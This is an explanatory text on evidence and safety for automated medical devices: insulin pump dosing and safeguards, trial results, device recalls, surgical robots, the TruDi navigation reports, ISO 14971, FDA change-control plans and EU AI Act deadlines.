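Counting hours also overstates the evidence, because homes differ. A thousand hours in one flat shows little about a house with a steep staircase, a crawling baby and a dog. Robotaxi companies can map a city before carrying passengers there, but a home robot starts work in rooms its engineers have never seen, and the owner may move the furniture the next day. If Figure's robot injured nobody in its 30 test homes, that result would still be consistent with the same trial injuring someone in up to about 10 percent of similar homes.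 This estimate would cover only making beds, folding towels and tidying living rooms.

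## Medical devices that act on the body

Before selling an insulin pump, its maker can measure whether people do better with the pump than without it. The maker gives the pump to volunteers, decides at random when each one uses it, and compares the results. Regulators can also tolerate fairly serious risks from a medical device, because the patient who bears most of the risk also benefits and has usually agreed to take the risk.

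### How an automated pump chooses a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An automated insulin delivery system measures their glucose and adjusts the dose for them. The 2012 review *Diabetes Technology* describes a fully integrated system as one in which readings reach the controller automatically, the controller responds in real time, and its commands go straight to the pump. (In some earlier studies, staff entered every reading and every dose by hand.)

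A typical system repeats four steps every few minutes:

1. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags several minutes behind the blood.
2. Software predicts glucose over the next few hours from recent readings, the meals that the user has entered, and the insulin already delivered.
3. The controller picks the dose that should keep glucose closest to a target.
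4. The pump delivers that dose, within set limits.

The main difficulty in automating insulin delivery is the delay between a dose and its effect. Rapid-acting insulin takes about 15 minutes to start working, peaks after an hour or more, and keeps working for several hours. Suppose a user's glucose is 12 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), the target is 6, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2. The pump gives 3 units. An hour later, only a fifth of that insulin has acted, and glucose is 10.8. A controller that considered only the latest reading would add (10.8 − 6)/2, or 2.4 units. Once all 5.4 units had acted, glucose would be down to 1.2 mmol/L, which can kill. No extra insulin was needed, because 2.4 units of the first dose had yet to act. Controllers therefore track this "insulin on board" and subtract it when calculating the next dose.

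Low blood sugar is the most urgent hazard. Below 3.9 mmol/L people may shake and sweat, and at much lower levels they can become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness. High blood sugar usually causes harm more slowly. But pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in reserve, so if insulin delivery stops completely, they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours.

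Many controllers predict glucose with equations that engineers wrote and fit only a few values to the user, so they are either borderline cases of embodied AI or not embodied AI at all. The trials therefore provide better evidence about automated dosing than about neural networks. A learned predictor would be subject to the same delay and need the same limits.

### Limiting the harm from a wrong prediction

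Suppose the sensor reads 14 mmol/L when the user's glucose is 6. The controller calculates a correction of 4 units of insulin, enough to lower glucose by 8 mmol/L, which is more than the user's actual level. If a separate program allows only 1 unit of automatic correction to be active at a time, glucose falls to 4, just inside the normal range. In this doer/checker design, the cap works however the controller arrived at its prediction.

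The cap also slows treatment when the reading of 14 is right, because the pump would need many hours to bring glucose down unless the user approved a larger dose. Designers who set the cap have to weigh this delay against the risk of an overdose when the reading is falsely high.

Most systems also suspend insulin and sound an alarm when they predict low blood sugar. This protection relies on the same sensor as the dosing, so a sensor that reads too high can cause the system to give too much insulin and also fail to suspend it or sound the alarm. If readings stop arriving, the pump can fall back to a fixed background rate that the user and doctor have chosen. For a pump, this is a better minimal risk condition than switching off.

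None of these measures deals well with a glucose sensor that reads too low. Abbott recalled certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors for this fault, which could lead users to eat too much or skip insulin. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by 7 January 2026. The FDA describes harm from users' own decisions, but an automated controller would also withhold insulin in response to a false low reading. A maximum dose doesn't prevent underdosing, and a minimum dose would be dangerous whenever the low reading was correct. The remedy is a second measurement, such as a finger-prick test when the reading doesn't match how the user feels.

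### What a randomised trial can show

*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a trial in 36 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each participant used an automated insulin delivery system for 12 days and a pump with a glucose sensor but no automated dosing for another 12 days, in random order. They lived at home without remote monitoring.

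| Share of time with glucose | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| In range (3.9–10.0 mmol/L) | 61% | 69% |
| In a tighter range (3.9–7.8) | 37% | 45% |
| Below 3.9 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Below 3.3 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

An increase of eight percentage points is nearly two more hours in range each day. Time with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L fell from about 50 minutes a day to 23. This drop matters because a controller could increase time in range by giving more insulin, but that would cause more lows. The researchers had designed their algorithm to be less aggressive than an earlier version.

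This crossover trial gives a cleaner comparison than road mileage can. Each person served as their own comparison, and the random order kept practice or a change of season from consistently favouring one system. To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo had to adjust for where they drive and for unreported crashes, and critics can dispute every adjustment. Glucose also changes all day, so 36 people produced plenty of data in 24 days each, whereas a robotaxi fleet may drive tens of millions of miles between serious crashes.

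Automated insulin delivery also improved glucose control in other trials. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automation increased the time glucose stayed in the normal range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* studied 26 people with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis, which makes glucose hard to control. Their glucose was in a target range 52.8 percent of the time with the automated system and 37.7 percent with their usual insulin.

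### What a trial misses

Thirty-six people using a system for 12 days gives 432 days of use. If a fault seriously injured each user once every ten years on average, there would be about an 89 percent chance of seeing no serious injuries in that time. Among 100,000 users, the same fault would seriously injure about 10,000 people a year.

Many faults are far rarer. Insulet found small tears in the tubing of some Omnipod devices, disposable insulin pumps that people stick to their skin, which could let insulin leak out before it reached the body. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* says the correction covered about 7 million pods, 60 percent of them already used or expired, and that there had been 24 reports of serious harm. That is roughly one report per 175,000 pods used or expired. At three days per pod, the trial of 36 people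 would have used 144. (Not everyone reports an injury, so the true rate may be higher.)

Trials also prepare their participants unusually well. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* describes a 12-week trial that began with a four-week training period on the pump and sensor. Some ordinary users will skip the instructions, enter meals late or ignore alarms. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 adults and children who set up a do-it-yourself system called Loop, either alone or with materials written by other users. Their average time in range rose from 67 to 73 percent over six months. This is reassuring about use outside a clinic, but the study had no randomised comparison group, and people who build their own insulin controller are probably more careful than most.

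Periods when the automation is off also matter. In the trial of 36 adults, the system was operational only 90.2 percent of the time, which leaves more than two hours a day without it. The dialysis trial had one severe low during the automated period, while the algorithm wasn't running. The algorithm therefore didn't choose a bad dose at that moment, but the system may still have contributed. If people lose practice at managing their own insulin, or don't notice that automation has stopped, returning control to them is a hazard that the maker has to analyse.

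Finally, a trial tests one version of the software, so it provides little evidence about next year's version. It also uses a few weeks of glucose readings as a proxy for what patients care about most, such as keeping their eyesight and kidney function over several decades.

### A false alarm that stops insulin

Insulin pumps check for blockages because a blocked tube stops delivery. Certain Tandem Mobi pumps could falsely detect a blockage and suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery, which might take hours if the user was asleep. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Tandem Diabetes, had linked 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths to the problem by 28 October 2026. The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification. Tandem told customers to stop using the affected pumps and sent new instructions to the users of other Mobi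 pumps.

The safeguard caused the harm it was meant to prevent. Stopping is a defensible response to a real blockage, because pressure can build up behind it and then release too much insulin at once. But a designer who treated "no insulin for several hours" as a hazard would look for a better response, such as retrying with tiny doses and making the alarm louder until someone answers. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 medical device recalls to know* describes a separate software fault in Mobi pumps that could also stop insulin, through false warnings of motor failure, with four serious injuries reported.

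Neither notice lists the dosing algorithm as a cause. Even perfect glucose prediction would not have helped, because the pump had stopped carrying out the algorithm's commands. Calculating an injury rate would also require the number of pumps in use and how long people used them.

### Robots that operate

With most surgical robots in hospitals, a surgeon moves the instruments from a console. A few robots take over narrower tasks. In one kind of knee operation, for example, the surgeon guides the saw while the robot keeps it inside a preset boundary.

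In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested SRT-H, a surgical robot system that learned from recorded demonstrations. One neural network takes camera images and produces an instruction in ordinary language, such as to grasp a duct or move an arm to the left. A second network converts the instruction into movements. The robot performed one stage of a gallbladder removal, a 17-step sequence of clipping and cutting a duct and an artery. It completed this stage on all eight gallbladders tested, without human help, and corrected its own mistakes about six times per procedure.

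The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The robot's eight successes in eight attempts are also consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 31 percent. Surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, so showing that a robot is no worse would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury.

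The self-corrections are promising, because a robot that can't recover from a missed grasp is no use in surgery. But they also mean that the robot made around 50 errors in eight procedures. It could try again because the gallbladders were dead, but in a living patient a failed attempt could tear the artery and leave much less time for another.

In 2022, an earlier Johns Hopkins robot stitched together sections of intestine in four live pigs under human supervision, using planned movements instead of learned ones. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) applies imitation learning to removing an appendix in a living body, using demonstrations recorded without a robot. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses open-source surgical videos as additional training material. Videos are plentiful, but they don't record how hard the surgeon pulled, which a robot also has to get right.

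Helping a surgeon seems a more realistic early use for a robot than operating alone. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates robots on suture following, in which an assistant manages the loose thread while the surgeon stitches, and concludes that such help is feasible. The surgeon stands over the wound and can stop at once if the robot pulls the wrong way. None of this work comes close to showing that a robot can safely perform a whole operation on a person by itself.

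### Navigation errors and recalls

Software can also injure a patient by giving the surgeon wrong information. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus operations, shows where the instruments are inside the patient's head. Acclarent, the company that distributed it, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, cites reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most reports alleged that TruDi had given the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. Two patients who had strokes have sued.

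Reports about TruDi rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, roughly a ninefold increase in the yearly rate. If surgeons also used it nine times as often, the risk per operation would be unchanged, but the published figures don't include the number of operations. Doctors may also have become more willing to report problems, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

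The machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon selects. Most reports complain about a different function, displaying the instrument's position, where errors could come from faulty tracking or from a scan that was badly aligned with the patient's head. The same surgeon performed both operations that ended in strokes, which makes it harder to separate the software's effect from other factors the operations shared.

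One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it did not design or manufacture TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. The reports justify an investigation, but they don't show that adding AI made the system more dangerous. Investigators could replay the recorded cases with the old and new software and compare the displayed positions with the true ones.

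Broader counts of recalls and incident reports also don't show how often the AI was at fault. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, 43 percent of which came within a year of authorisation. According to Tuoi Tre News, that is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But a recall can result from a faulty battery as well as a faulty algorithm. Reuters found 1,401 reports to the FDA about products on the agency's list of AI devices, and only 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Most products on that list interpret medical images, so the figures are even weaker evidence about pumps and robots.

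The early recalls suggest that some problems appear only after many patients use a device. Most AI-enabled devices can reach the American market without a trial on patients, because the maker can cite an earlier authorised device, even one with no AI. A pump tested in a good randomised trial therefore has stronger evidence for it than much of the AI in hospitals.

### Risk and benefit for the same person

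Device makers manage these risks under ISO 14971, which sets out a sequence of work:

1. Identify the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be.
2. Compare each risk with limits that the company set in advance.
3. Reduce the risks that are too high, first by changing the design, then with protective measures such as alarms, and only then with warnings and training.
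4. If a risk still exceeds the limit and the company can't practicably reduce it further, weigh it against the medical benefit.
5. Judge all the remaining risks together.
6. Keep collecting information after the device goes on sale, and revise the analysis.

The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, but its ranking of measures to reduce risk is still useful. For the false blockage alarms, fixing the pump so that it doesn't stop when there is no blockage would rank above writing new instructions.

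Suppose that, among 1,000 users in a year, automated dosing causes 2 severe lows that wouldn't otherwise have happened and prevents 20. Most people with diabetes would accept that risk, since the same person runs it and gets the protection. Each user can also weigh the risk against their own benefit, which is larger for someone who no longer feels the warning signs of a low than for someone whose glucose is already steady. If robotaxis caused and prevented injuries in similar numbers, the 2 people hurt might be pedestrians who never chose to ride in one. This difference is a good reason to allow a medical device to pose risks to its user that would be unacceptable for a bystander.

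Consent has limits, though. People who bought a Mobi pump didn't agree to a fault they hadn't heard of. Parents decide for young children, and a patient under anaesthetic can't object when the navigation display looks wrong. Medical devices can also endanger bystanders. A pump user who passes out while driving may hit someone who gets no benefit from the pump, so the manufacturer's risk analysis has to include bystanders.

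### Approving updates in advance

A maker that retrains a dosing algorithm would ordinarily have to ask the FDA to review any significant change. Since a pump may improve with every month of new data, repeated reviews could keep old software in use for longer than necessary. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes when it first reviews the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should contain three parts:

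1. **The changes:** what the maker intends to modify.
2. **The method:** how it will develop, test and release each modification.
3. **The impact:** what benefits and risks the modifications could bring, and how the testing deals with those risks.

The FDA reviews a device's predetermined change control plan along with the rest of the application. If it authorises the device, the maker can later make the changes listed in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

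Suppose a company makes an insulin pump for adults with type 1 diabetes. A plan could allow the company to retrain the glucose predictor on new readings from similar adults while keeping the dose limits fixed. The plan could not reasonably extend the pump to pregnant women, who need tighter glucose targets and whose insulin needs change from month to month. That would change the device's intended users, so the company should submit a new application with new evidence.

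The method must include pass criteria set in advance. Suppose the plan requires a retrained model to have a lower average error and no increase in the share of approaching lows it misses. If retraining cuts the average error from 1.2 to 1.0 mmol/L but raises the share of missed lows from 2 to 3 percent, the model fails, and the company can't release it under the plan. Without the second condition, the company could have released a pump that was more accurate on average but more dangerous. Updates to vehicle fleets also involve hidden trade-offs like this, but American robotaxi companies don't need a regulator to approve their tests beforehand.

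The arrangement depends on reviewers who can spot a missing condition. A weak plan could do more damage than a weak review of a single update, because the plan authorises a series of updates. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 or so AI scientists in one of the FDA's key units had been laid off or had left voluntarily since early 2025, and former employees said that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The US health department says the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

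### European deadlines

European device law already requires makers to manage risk and provide clinical evidence. The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in devices that an outside organization must assess, such as insulin pumps. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the main high-risk duties to these products from 2 August 2028. The earlier date was 2 August 2027, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

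The medical device industry had wanted a single set of rules within device law, not just a delay. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI received an exemption while medical devices did not. But the regulation does let the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal or better protection. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for rules tailored to medical AI, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. This is a committee's position and hasn't changed the 2028 date.

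The new duties apply to devices already on the market by 2 August 2028 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore have a reason to delay a safety improvement that might count as a significant change. The Commission could reduce that incentive by explaining early which updates to a dosing algorithm would count as significant.
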